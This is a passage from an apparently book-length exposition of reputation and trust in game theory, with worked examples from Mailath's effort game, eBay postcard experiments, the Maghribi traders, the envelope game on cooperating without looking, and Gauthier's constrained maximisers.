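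The result holds even if the other player knows that it faces a maximiser, as long as the maximiser isn't sure that the other player knows. The maximiser keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the other player, which pretends to be deceived because it profits too. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, reports a laboratory test in which the model appeared to predict behaviour well.

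A firm with a stream of one-time customers can count on even more. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses a game in which a firm chooses its level of effort while a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

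Low effort always earns the firm more in any single round, so if the game is played only once, the customer buys the cheap product and each side gets a payoff of 1. If the game repeats forever and customers know they face a maximiser, the firm's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2 when δ is at least 0.5.

Most of these outcomes are ruled out if customers are slightly unsure what kind of firm they face. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) assumed that customers see all past play and think the firm might always take the action it would most like to commit to, which here is high effort. They proved that a sufficiently patient firm then earns nearly as much in any equilibrium as it would if it could openly commit to that action.

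*Lecture 9*, a set of MIT teaching notes by Wolitzky (2024), gives a short proof. A customer buys the cheap product only if she puts the chance of high effort at one half or less. If she puts it below one half and the firm makes the effort anyway, later customers must more than double their estimate of the probability that the firm is committed. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most six times if the estimate starts at 1 per cent, and at most 19 times if it starts at one in a million.

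The firm earns nothing in those rounds and 2 in the others. Even if six bad rounds come at the beginning, it averages at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.47 at δ = 0.95 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. A maximiser can always get this much by imitation, so it won't accept less.

A patient maximiser gets the same orders as a trustworthy firm if customers expect its high effort to continue, even if they aren't sure it is committed. But this depends on some firms being trustworthy. If customers were certain that no firm was committed, they would learn nothing from high effort and might keep buying cheap products forever. Even a handful of trustworthy firms is enough for every patient maximiser to benefit.

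By the same reasoning, an agent can benefit from a reputation that has nothing to do with honesty. Wolitzky's notes begin with a chain store that might be committed to fighting every rival, however much it loses. Rivals stay out of nearly all its markets, so a maximising store profits from appearing committed to fighting.

### When a reputation never gets started

Customers in Mailath's game see the firm's effort whichever product they buy, but the workshop can't find out whether a seller would deliver unless it orders. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee weakens in games like this, because nobody can tell an honest seller from a cheat until someone orders. A new seller may have to sell at a loss to get its first order. If the workshop puts the chance of delivery at 0.3, it will pay at most 30 for a part that costs 40 to make. The seller then loses at least 10 on its first delivery and has to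 earn it back later.

Some agents don't last long enough to recover their early losses. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that dealings may end while partners still doubt an agent, which can prevent it from ever building a reputation. For example, a firm that can survive only four bad rounds gets no help from a guarantee that may begin after six.

Reputation building can also fail when both sides are equally patient, as two long-term partners may be, because each can wait for the other to prove itself. Wolitzky describes a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose a certain action and nothing otherwise. Each player has a small chance of being committed to that action. Although their interests coincide completely, the game has equilibria in which patient players average almost nothing.

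### Noisy records

Customers often see results without seeing effort. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal nine times out of ten if the cook tries hard and five times out of ten otherwise. If customers know that the owner is a maximiser, they must sometimes respond to a bad meal by buying a cheaper one next time, even when the cook did try, because otherwise the owner would have no reason to make the effort. By Mailath's formula, the owner's best average payoff per round is then 2 − (1 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 1.75. If customers knew that the owner was committed to high effort, they could ignore bad luck, and the owner would earn 2, a gain of 0.25 per round from being recognised as trustworthy.

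A patient maximiser that might be committed can again expect nearly 2, but it can't keep its reputation for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, considered a maximiser that imitates a committed type whose conduct wouldn't be an equilibrium in a single round. After many good meals, one bad one hardly changes anyone's opinion, so the owner can cut corners now and then and lose almost nothing by it. Over time these lapses add up, and customers are almost certain to learn what kind of owner they have.

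The trustworthy owner thus ends up with a better reputation than the maximiser, but not necessarily with more money. The maximiser lapses because lapsing is profitable, and it may lose its reputation so far in the future that the loss matters little today. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations require some fresh source of doubt, such as a chance that the agent's type has changed. If a restaurant may change hands without anyone noticing, even an owner with a long record has to keep proving itself.

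### The price that keeps a seller honest

Customers can also make honesty worthwhile by paying for it. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler analysed this in 1981. Suppose a good product costs c_h to make and a bad one c_l, customers can't tell them apart before paying, and all of them abandon a seller that has ever sold a bad one. At a price p, an honest seller earns p − c_h in every round, while a cheat earns p − c_l once. Honesty pays if

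(p − c_h)/(1 − δ) ≥ p − c_l, which rearranges to p ≥ c_h + (1 − δ)(c_h − c_l)/δ.

With costs of 10 and 6, the price must be at least 10.44 at δ = 0.9 and 14 at δ = 0.5. For the machine part, where the honest cost is 40 and a cheat produces nothing, the formula gives 40/δ, the same threshold as in repeated dealings with one customer. If only a quarter of bad products are discovered, the premium must be four times as large, so the price at δ = 0.9 rises from 10.44 to 11.78.

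New competitors would normally undercut a price above cost. Here, customers have good reason to turn down a discount, because a maximiser charging 10.20 would earn more by cheating. A trustworthy newcomer would deliver a good product at 10.20, but customers who can't tell it from a maximiser have no reason to believe that.

Competition can also use up the premium that a trustworthy seller earns on every sale, because the seller may have paid for it in advance. At δ = 0.9, a good name is worth 0.44/(1 − 0.9), or about 4.44, to a seller that makes one sale a round, so sellers will spend up to that much to acquire one. They might sell below cost at first, or pay for a shopfront and advertising that would be worthless if they left the trade.

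### Choosing partners

A good reputation can also attract better partners. Biologists describe "biological markets", in which individuals compete for the best partners and avoid bad ones. Each then has a reason to look more generous than its rivals, and this competitive helping can raise cooperation above the level that repeated dealings alone would support.

*Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, by Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, models the choice between an able partner, who can give more, and a willing one, who is more willing to give. Suppose the able partner provides 6 a round but stays for only four rounds, the willing one provides 4 a round for ten rounds, and cooperating costs 1 a round. A cooperator earns (6 − 1) × 4 = 20 with the able partner and (4 − 1) × 10 = 30 with the willing one. A defector gets only one round from either before the partner retaliates, so it prefers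 the able partner's 6 to the willing partner's 4. Choosing the willing partner is therefore a sign that the chooser is a cooperator too.

Across nine experiments, people who chose the willing partner were more likely to attract partners themselves. They also gave more in an economic game and scored lower on a measure of manipulativeness. Even people who had picked the able partner preferred others who had picked the willing one. But Dhaliwal and colleagues also cite evidence that people claim to value kindness more than their choices suggest, and note that people may keep working with an objectionable colleague who is talented or powerful enough. So a reliable agent may still lose partners to a rival with much more to offer.

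A more direct test of competitive helping gave a mixed result. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*, recruited 2,253 people online. Some received 50 cents and could spend up to 45 of it, either on helping a stranger who had received an unfair share of some money or on punishing the person responsible. In some versions, a bystander then learned what two of these people had spent and picked one as the second player in a trust game with money, like the one Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran.

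In an experiment by Batistoni and colleagues, bystanders tended to pick whoever had spent more, especially on helping, and sent bigger spenders more money. Bigger spenders also proved more trustworthy, so this trust was well placed. People spent more when they knew that a bystander would see their choice, but there was no clear further increase when the bystander could also choose between them. Earlier experiments had found that people give more when they compete for partners, so this one doesn't settle whether partner choice makes people more generous. Only about half of the participants answered all the comprehension questions correctly, which may have made differences harder to detect.

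Being able to choose partners also gives an agent power over them. In the experiment that Hilbe and colleagues described, the players who could replace their partners cooperated less themselves. Reliable agents benefit most when they can also leave their partners.

### Selling postcards on eBay

The value of a good reputation is hard to measure in real markets, because sellers with good reputations also tend to have better goods and write better descriptions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with the help of John Swanson, an established dealer who became a co-author. Buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other after a sale, and everyone could see a seller's score, which was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. Swanson's was above 2,000.

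An established seller of vintage postcards put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no ratings. In the 198 pairs that the team could analyse, 63 per cent of the lots under his own name sold, compared with 56 per cent of the others. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay him 8.1 per cent more than the new identities, or a little over a dollar on a typical lot.

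The estimate is imprecise. It is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.044), but the 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 18 per cent. Some of the premium may also reflect bidders' own experience with Swanson rather than his public score. People who had already rated him made up 24 per cent of the bidders counted across the lots sold under his own name, compared with 11 per cent across the new sellers' lots.

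A premium of this size could be enough to keep a seller honest. If new sellers' prices just covered their costs, and one cheat permanently ruined a seller's reputation, an 8.1 per cent premium would deter even a seller that could pocket the whole price, as long as δ from one sale to the next was at least 0.925. A dealer with dozens of sales a week easily meets that. But one complaint among 2,000 positive ratings barely lowers a seller's score, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often a seller could cheat before losing its good reputation.

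In a second experiment, complaints seemed to do no harm. Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more matched pairs. Sellers with complaints sold 40 per cent of their lots and sellers without them sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sellers without complaints didn't get higher prices either.

A record disciplines sellers only if buyers look at it, and buyers were ignoring useful information. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings caused problems in 0.71 per cent of later sales if their record was clean, and in 2.5 per cent if it contained one neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never opened the detailed record. They cite another study in which the share of negative ratings began to affect prices only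 after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century (Greif 1989, 1993). They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily steal from them or lie about the price. Greif concluded from letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired agents from within the group, passed on news of misconduct, and all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them until he made amends. In one of Greif's examples, merchants as far away as Sicily broke off dealings with an agent in Jerusalem whom a trader had accused of embezzlement.

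Collective punishment lowers the wage needed to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent with a discount factor δ of 0.8 can steal 100 instead of earning his yearly wage w. If every merchant then shuns him for good, he does at least as well by staying honest when w/(1 − 0.8) ≥ 100, so a wage of 20 is enough. If only the victim shuns him and he finds a new employer after one idle year, he loses only this year's wage and the next. The condition is then w + 0.8w ≥ 100, which requires a wage of about 56.

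Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged Greif's account in 2012. They re-examined the disputes he had cited and argued that these didn't show a coalition punishing cheats collectively. They also pointed to evidence that the traders used courts and did business with people outside the group. On their reading, reputation mattered to the Maghribis much as it does to merchants anywhere, and the law supported it. Greif replied in the same year that they had misread the letters. He accepted that the traders had access to courts but argued that these played little part in governing overseas agents, because a distant judge could hardly verify what the agents had done.

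Both sides accept that the traders cared about their reputations. They disagree about whether reputation sustained the trade without legal enforcement, and the surviving letters are patchy enough to leave the question open. Resting a general claim about reputation on this case alone would be risky.

### New names, false praise and spent records

A bad reputation does little to deter a seller that can start again under a new name. eBay's users could register again and start from zero. In the earlier example, the product costs 10 to make well and 6 to make badly, and δ is 0.9. A seller that cheats saves 4 now and starts again in the next round, so it is deterred only if a fresh start costs at least 4/0.9, or 4.44, which is the full value of a good name. Customers can't distinguish a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so the beginner has to pay this too. Resnick and colleagues likewise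 conclude that buyers need to put sellers without ratings at some disadvantage.

A seller can also fake its record. Resnick and colleagues showed how easy this is when they planted their negative ratings by creating fictitious buyers. Invented praise makes real praise less informative. Suppose 95 per cent of an honest seller's reviews are good, compared with 50 per cent of a cheat's. A buyer who thinks the two equally likely and reads one good review should raise their estimate of the chance that the seller is honest from 50 to 66 per cent. If the cheat buys enough false reviews to reach 90 per cent, the same review raises it only to 51 per cent. If a set of false reviews costs less than 4.44, a cheat can buy its way back into the market and still come out ahead.

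Someone may build a genuine record of honest dealing only because they plan to exploit it later. eBay's score gave a buyer's rating the same weight whatever the item cost, so a seller could earn a good name selling postcards at 15 dollars a lot and then use it to cheat someone buying an electric guitar. Electric guitars sold for an average of 1,621 dollars in one of the studies that Resnick and colleagues list.

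Wolitzky describes a model in which such betrayals recur forever because customers can see only a limited number of past rounds. Their trust grows gradually after each betrayal. Once that betrayal has dropped out of view, the maximiser looks the same to them as a seller that has been honest for fifty years, and it exploits them again.

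## Keeping agreements without weighing the cost each time

A seller with a long record of honest deliveries may never have had a good enough reason to cheat. The workshop could learn more by watching how the seller decides, especially whether it checks what it would gain by cheating. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once and wary of one who first asks how many pages there are. Their model, the envelope game, shows when this wariness makes sense and when an agent can benefit from refusing to calculate.

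### The envelope game

The two players can stand for the seller and the workshop. In each round, the workshop orders a part, and the seller receives a sealed envelope containing a rival customer's offer for the same part. The offer is low with probability p and high otherwise. The seller chooses whether to open the envelope, then either delivers the part to the workshop or cheats by selling it to the rival. The workshop sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If it doesn't, there is another round with probability w.

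A delivery is worth a to the seller and b to the workshop. If the seller sells to the rival instead, it gets c_l when the rival's offer is low and c_h when it is high, both more than a, and the workshop gets d, which is a loss. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that low offers, which have probability p, are more common than high ones, and that the workshop would lose on average from a seller that delivered only when the offer was low (pb + (1 − p)d < 0).

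Suppose a = 1, b = 1, d = −5, c_l = 2 and c_h = 10, with p and w both 0.8. Then one offer in five is high, and the relationship lasts five rounds on average if the workshop never ends it. The table gives each side's expected total, with the seller's first.

| Seller's strategy | Workshop leaves if the seller looks | Workshop leaves only if cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always delivers | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
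| Looks, always delivers | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Looks, delivers only if the offer is low | 2.8, −0.2 | 7.8, −0.6 |
| Always cheats | 3.6, −5 | 3.6, −5 |

A seller that never looks earns 1 a round for an average of five rounds, or a/(1 − w) = 5. If the workshop leaves whenever the seller looks, a seller that has opened the envelope might as well cheat whatever the offer, because it is losing the customer anyway. That brings it 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

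a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h,

which holds here because 5 is more than 3.6.

If the workshop doesn't mind the seller looking and leaves only when cheated, a seller that looks must be willing to deliver even when the offer is high. The relationship must then be worth at least as much as the high offer, a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, but here it is worth 5 and the high offer is worth 10. A seller that doesn't look only has to weigh the relationship against the average temptation rather than the largest.

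With these payoffs, steady cooperation requires a relationship that would last at least 3.6 rounds on average if the seller doesn't look, and at least ten if it does. Between those lengths, the workshop can count on every delivery only from a seller that doesn't look.

The selective seller in the third row behaves like the maximiser of earlier sections and averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 a round. If the workshop sees it look and leaves, the seller gets only one round's 2.8. If the seller can hide its looking, the workshop stays until it cheats, so the relationship survives each round with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the seller earns 2.8/(1 − 0.64), or about 7.8. The workshop loses about 0.6 over the whole relationship, so it would refuse to deal with this seller if it knew what the seller was doing. A seller that never looks earns 5, so not looking is an advantage only if the workshop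 can see whether the seller looks.

### Why a partner should object to looking

In the first row of the table, where sellers never look, the workshop earns 5 whether or not it objects to looking, so it seems to have no reason to pay attention. Hoffman and colleagues reply that if there is even a small chance that the seller will look, the workshop does better to watch for it. A workshop that keeps a selective seller can expect to lose money, and it can avoid further losses by leaving.

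Not every partner has to be this watchful. If a share x of workshops leave when the seller looks and the rest leave only when cheated, a selective seller can expect 2.8x + 7.8(1 − x). A seller that never looks earns 5, so it does at least as well as the selective seller only if x is at least about 0.56.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which strategies spread when they earned more than others. They tried 50 values of a, each with 10,000 random starting mixtures of strategies. The populations settled into one of three patterns. In one, the first players always cheated and most of their partners left at once. In another, the first players never looked, and enough of their partners objected to looking to stop it from spreading. In the last, some first players looked and others didn't, but all cooperated. No player in these simulations reasons about the game, so a gut feeling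 against looking could spread in the same way.

Distrust is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs, so a population can remain stuck in it even when everyone would be better off if people cooperated without first checking the cost.

The partner objects only to a narrow kind of calculation. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that voters want politicians to calculate how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their own chances of re-election. Likewise, the workshop would be glad for its seller to think hard about which steel to use, and has reason to worry only when the seller starts working out what it could gain by breaking its word.

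### When looking is hard to see

The envelope game assumes that nobody can look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues consider this realistic, at least in some settings, because people reveal that they are looking by the questions they ask or the time they take to answer. They contrast the game with a theory of the economist Robert Frank, in which emotions such as love visibly commit people to staying with a partner. Critics objected that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. The envelope game avoids this objection because it works even if people can leave, as long as others can see whether they looked.

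That condition is still hard to meet for a firm that can read its offers in private, but detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the workshop has a chance v of noticing each time the seller looks, and leaves if it does. The relationship with a selective seller then survives each round with probability 0.64(1 − v), so the seller's total is 2.8/(1 − 0.64(1 − v)). This falls to 5, the total from not looking, when v is about 0.31. The seller therefore does better not to look if the workshop notices one look in three.

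False alarms do more damage than missed looks. If the workshop wrongly suspects the seller in one round out of ten, and leaves when it does, the relationship survives each round with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An honest seller then expects 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57, slightly less than the 3.6 it would get by cheating at once, so cooperation without looking is no longer an equilibrium.

When looking is completely hidden, selective sellers can benefit from the trust that other sellers have earned. Suppose some sellers never look, the rest are selective, and the workshop can decline to deal. It gains 5 on average from a seller that never looks and loses 0.56 on a selective one, so it will order if more than 10 per cent of sellers never look. The selective sellers then earn 7.8 each, while those that never look earn 5. If sellers copy whoever earns more, the share that never look falls to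 a tenth, at which point the workshop gains nothing by ordering from anyone.

### A single encounter

The advantage of not looking doesn't depend on repeated dealings. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, analysed a version with only one round. The seller first decides whether to open the envelope, while the workshop watches. The workshop then orders or walks away, and walking away leaves both with nothing. If the workshop orders, the seller then delivers or cheats.

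In this version, a low offer is worth less to the seller than an honest sale, so a seller that looks at the offer delivers when it is low and cheats when it is high. In the simulations, an honest sale was worth 4 to each side. Cheating when the offer was low gained the seller 1 and lost the workshop 2, while cheating when it was high gained the seller 5 and lost the workshop 10. The table applies these payoffs to three chances of a low offer.

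| Chance of a low offer | Workshop's average payoff if the seller looks | Seller's average payoff from cheating without looking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.6 | 4.6 | No order, and both get 0 |
| 0.4 | −4.4 | 3.4 | The seller doesn't look and delivers, and both get 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | The seller looks and averages 4.2, and the workshop averages 1.2 |

When only one offer in ten is low, even a seller that hasn't looked would cheat, because the average offer is worth 4.6 and delivering is worth 4. The workshop therefore doesn't order. When four in ten are low, a seller that hasn't looked does better to deliver, but one that has looked is too risky for the workshop to deal with. When eight in ten are low, high offers are so rare that the workshop can make money even from a seller that looks and delivers only when the offer is low, so the seller can look without losing the order.

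In general, the seller cooperates without looking if

(c_h − a)/(c_h − c_l) ≤ p < −d_h/(b − d_h),

where d_h is the workshop's payoff when the seller cheats on a high offer. With these numbers, p must be between 0.25 and 0.71. If cheating instead cost the workshop 10 when the offer was low and 2 when it was high, the range would shrink to between 0.25 and 0.33. A visible limit on an agent's conduct is thus worth most when the agent is most tempted to cheat in exactly the cases where cheating does the most harm.

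The one-round version also avoids a criticism of the original. In the repeated game's equilibrium, a seller that has looked once must cheat ever after, even when the offer is low. Hilbe and colleagues admit that a real person who looked would probably still cooperate when there was little to gain by cheating. In the one-round version, sellers who look do cooperate in that case, and each set of payoffs has only one equilibrium.

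In the bottom row of the table, the maximiser gets 4.2 by looking and would get only 4 otherwise, but this holds only if the workshop has no other seller to go to. If a second seller visibly leaves its envelope sealed, the workshop can expect 4 from that seller and only 1.2 from the selective one. The selective seller would then lose the whole order by trying to gain an extra 0.2. Partner choice can therefore reward a bounded agent even where a partner without alternatives would tolerate a calculating one.

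### Excuses that nobody can check

An agent that never considers the cost of keeping an agreement will keep it even when it has a good reason to break it. For example, the seller will ship a part to the workshop even when a hospital needs it. The workshop might excuse a late delivery in such a case, but then it has to decide which excuses to believe.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, model this choice. Each agent first has the chance to do a job that benefits others, but sometimes real hardship makes the job not worth doing. Others see whether the agent did the job, but can't always tell whether it had a good excuse, and then decide whether to trust it in later dealings. The agents differ only in how patient they are, and the patient ones repay trust because they want to be trusted again.

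Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, of whom 60 per cent are patient enough to repay trust. A fifth of all suppliers, or 200, face real hardship and skip the job, and 120 of these would repay trust. Of the 800 without hardship, suppose that 30 per cent, or 240, skip the job because they are impatient, and that none of these would repay trust. If one in ten of their false excuses succeeds, 24 of them pass as hardship cases. A customer who trusts everyone with a plausible excuse is then right in 120 cases out of 224, or 54 per cent.

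In Lie-Panis and colleagues' numerical example, trusting a supplier costs a customer 1 and returns 2 if the supplier repays that trust, so customers need to be right at least half the time. A lenient rule that accepts excuses meets this threshold, with customers right 54 per cent of the time. But if four in ten false excuses succeed, 96 impatient suppliers pass as hardship cases, and customers are right in only 120 of 296 cases, or 41 per cent. They should then stop accepting excuses, but they can still trust suppliers that did the job, since at least 60 per cent of those will repay them.

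A rigid rule like this keeps cooperation going where a flexible one would fail, but it is wasteful. In the same example, doing the job during hardship costs the supplier 2 and benefits others by only 0.75. The most patient suppliers do it anyway to protect their reputations, while other suppliers lose their customers' trust despite having good excuses.

Lie-Panis and colleagues expect rigid rules to be more common among strangers and in short relationships, and flexible ones among friends and family, or where hardship is easy to verify. Their prediction comes from a mathematical model and no new data, but it fits the workshop's position. A new customer who can't check a seller's excuses has good reason to prefer one that never makes any, while a customer of twenty years may prefer a seller that can recognise an emergency.

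### Whether people reward it

These models require partners to notice when an agent doesn't calculate and to trust it more as a result. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this in two experiments with economic games. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. The other measured how long they spent considering the cost. Some participants knew that others would see how they reached their decision, and for the rest the process was hidden.

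In both experiments, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers correctly judged that people who cooperated without calculating were more trustworthy than those who calculated first.

A later attempt to repeat this work failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from papers published in one leading journal between 2015 and 2018. In 54 per cent of them, the effect was statistically significant and in the original direction, which counted as a successful replication. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the experiment by Jordan and colleagues among the failures, in an entry with the same title as the original paper, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*.

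The failure is serious but limited. Holzmeister and colleagues retested only one result from each paper, and they warn that the outcome needn't carry over to a paper's other results. Jordan and colleagues had made at least three separate claims, about how people behave when observed, whom observers trust and who deserves that trust. The replications had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original, but they would miss an effect half the original size about one time in three. The result may therefore be real but smaller than originally reported.

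Engeler and Raihani (2024) tested the separate claims more directly in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. They set out to repeat the work on helping and extend it to people who pay to punish a cheat. The plan covered five experiments and 13,060 participants, according to *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*, the researchers' account of the project. Observers saw whether someone had checked the personal cost before deciding to help, then chose how much of their own money to entrust to that person.

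People who helped without checking the cost were again more trustworthy than those who checked first, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. This uncertainty matters for the envelope game because a seller that doesn't look earns more only if enough partners reward it for not looking. If most partners don't care, the seller does better to look, as in the calculation with the 56 per cent threshold.

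The advantage of not calculating didn't extend to punishment. Engeler and Raihani found no sign that people who punished without checking the cost were more trustworthy than those who checked first. Among people who chose not to punish, however, those who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy. Engeler and Raihani had noted beforehand that hesitation is harder to interpret when the choice is whether to punish, because someone who hesitates may be worried about harming another person. They also tested whether it matters if people consider the effect on the other person rather than the cost to themselves, and got mixed results. The distinction Hoffman and colleagues draw between these two kinds of calculation therefore lacks firm experimental support.

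In another experiment, reported in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) studied generosity that people might have faked. They asked participants to choose between a generous and a mean way of dividing some money. Some knew from the start that they would play a trust game afterwards and that their choice might matter in it, while others didn't. In the trust game, some could reveal or conceal what they had chosen, and others could lie about it.

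A generous choice won more trust when the person making it hadn't known it would matter and when the other player could be sure it was real. This supports the view that people discount good behaviour that might be strategic. Ungenerous participants lied about their choices when they could, and then betrayed the trust they received. This illustrates the danger of hidden looking, because an agent that can misreport its behaviour will do so when it has the most to hide.

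### Rules or predictability

Partners may value a limit on an agent's conduct for its own sake, or only because it helps them predict what the agent will do. To try to separate these explanations, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *The search for predictable moral partners*, asked 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani, members of an indigenous people of Papua, to judge people who had to choose between following a moral rule and harming one person to save several. Participants preferred those who followed the rule to utilitarians, who would do whatever produced the best result overall. But the preference disappeared when the utilitarians' behaviour was predictable.

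This suggests that a calculating agent could do as well as a rule-follower if others could foresee what it would decide. The workshop can't predict what the selective seller will do, because the seller's conduct depends on offers the workshop never sees. If the workshop could see them too, it could order only in months when the rival's offer was low, and the selective seller would deliver every time. But the seller would still lose the orders in the other months, which a seller that never looked at rival offers would keep.

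Turpin and colleagues measured how people judged others' moral character, and a good opinion doesn't always lead to a contract. The utilitarians in their study also considered everyone's benefit, whereas the maximising seller considers only its own. If the seller became predictable, the workshop might learn only that it should expect to be cheated.

### Whether self-interest leaves out trust

Kuipers objected that the selfish payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma leave out trust. One reply is that in the envelope game, an agent that wants only its own gain can do best by keeping its agreements without checking what it would give up, even though the payoffs include nothing for being trusted and no dislike of breaking promises.

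Kuipers is still right about an agent that recalculates in every round. Such an agent can't earn more than 3.6 against a workshop that leaves when it sees the seller look, however clever the agent is. But selfish payoffs can also favour a disposition that rules out this kind of calculation, as long as others can see that disposition. The philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximiser is based on a similar idea. It keeps agreements because it benefits from being disposed to keep them.

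An agent that adopts a limit out of self-interest will keep it only as long as doing so benefits the agent on average. With the original payoffs, a seller that never looks will pass up a high offer of 10 without knowing it. It would do the same for high offers of up to 17, where the average temptation reaches 5. Above that, it would do better to cheat without opening the envelope.

The same happens if high offers become more common. If they rise from one in five to two in five, the average temptation becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, which is more than the relationship is worth. Hoffman and colleagues give a similar account of love, in which a single temptation won't make people fall out of love, but a lasting change in their prospects, such as unexpected success, may. An agent that was trustworthy however large the temptation would go on delivering even then. A workshop that has only seen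 its seller leave envelopes sealed can rely on the seller through the occasional high offer, but should reconsider that trust if the seller's other business booms.

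## Proving in advance that one will keep an agreement

A new customer has never seen the seller leave an envelope sealed and may know nobody who has dealt with the seller. An honest seller therefore needs to offer evidence of its disposition that a cheat can't easily copy.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier worked out how accurately agents must judge each other's trustworthiness before being trustworthy benefits them. He compared two kinds of agent, both of which want the most for themselves. A straightforward maximiser defects whenever it would gain by defecting. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it takes to be another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. The agents meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma.

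Gauthier set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the exploited cooperator's payoff at 0. Mutual defection pays u′, and mutual cooperation pays a larger amount, u″. The result also depends on three probabilities:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator, and so loses out to it.

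In all other meetings both agents defect and get u′. On average, each kind of agent can therefore expect:

Constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

Straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained maximiser does better if rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

Dividing the standard payoffs by 5 gives u′ = 0.2 and u″ = 0.6, and the condition becomes p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

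| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 |

Constrained maximisers need much better judgment when they are rare, because they then meet many more cheats than partners. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4. In a population that is half constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1.7 on the original scale and a straightforward one 1.4. If only a tenth are constrained, the averages fall to 0.98 and 1.08. If agents copy whoever earns more, constrained maximisers take over when they start as more than a fifth of the population and die out when they start as less.

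The formula leaves out agents that cooperate with everyone, which straightforward maximisers can exploit every time. If 40 per cent of agents are constrained maximisers, 40 per cent are straightforward maximisers and 20 per cent always cooperate, and the constrained maximisers cooperate with those who always cooperate, then constrained maximisers get an average payoff of 1.96 and straightforward maximisers get 2.12. Trustworthy agents can therefore lose their advantage when some other agents cooperate with everyone.

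### Pretending to be constrained

An obvious objection is that an agent would do best by appearing constrained without being so, because it would then get 5 from every constrained maximiser it met.

Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. Others will sometimes detect a pretender, and q already includes the cases where they don't. He added that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at spotting pretenders.

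But pretenders also have good reason to get better at pretending. If half the population is constrained and p is 0.8, the condition fails once q rises above 0.32. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how well real agents can detect pretence, which the formula can't determine.

Celeste Friend objected in 2001 that people often become easier to read only after trust has grown between them. If so, translucency is partly a result of cooperation and does little to explain how strangers begin to cooperate. She also argued that very translucent people would reveal the self-interest behind their constraint, which could make others less willing to cooperate.

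Even a sincere constrained maximiser would gain more by defecting once its disposition has persuaded its partner to cooperate. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics reply that it might be rational to take a pill that makes one act irrationally, but the later acts would still be irrational.

### Emotions as evidence

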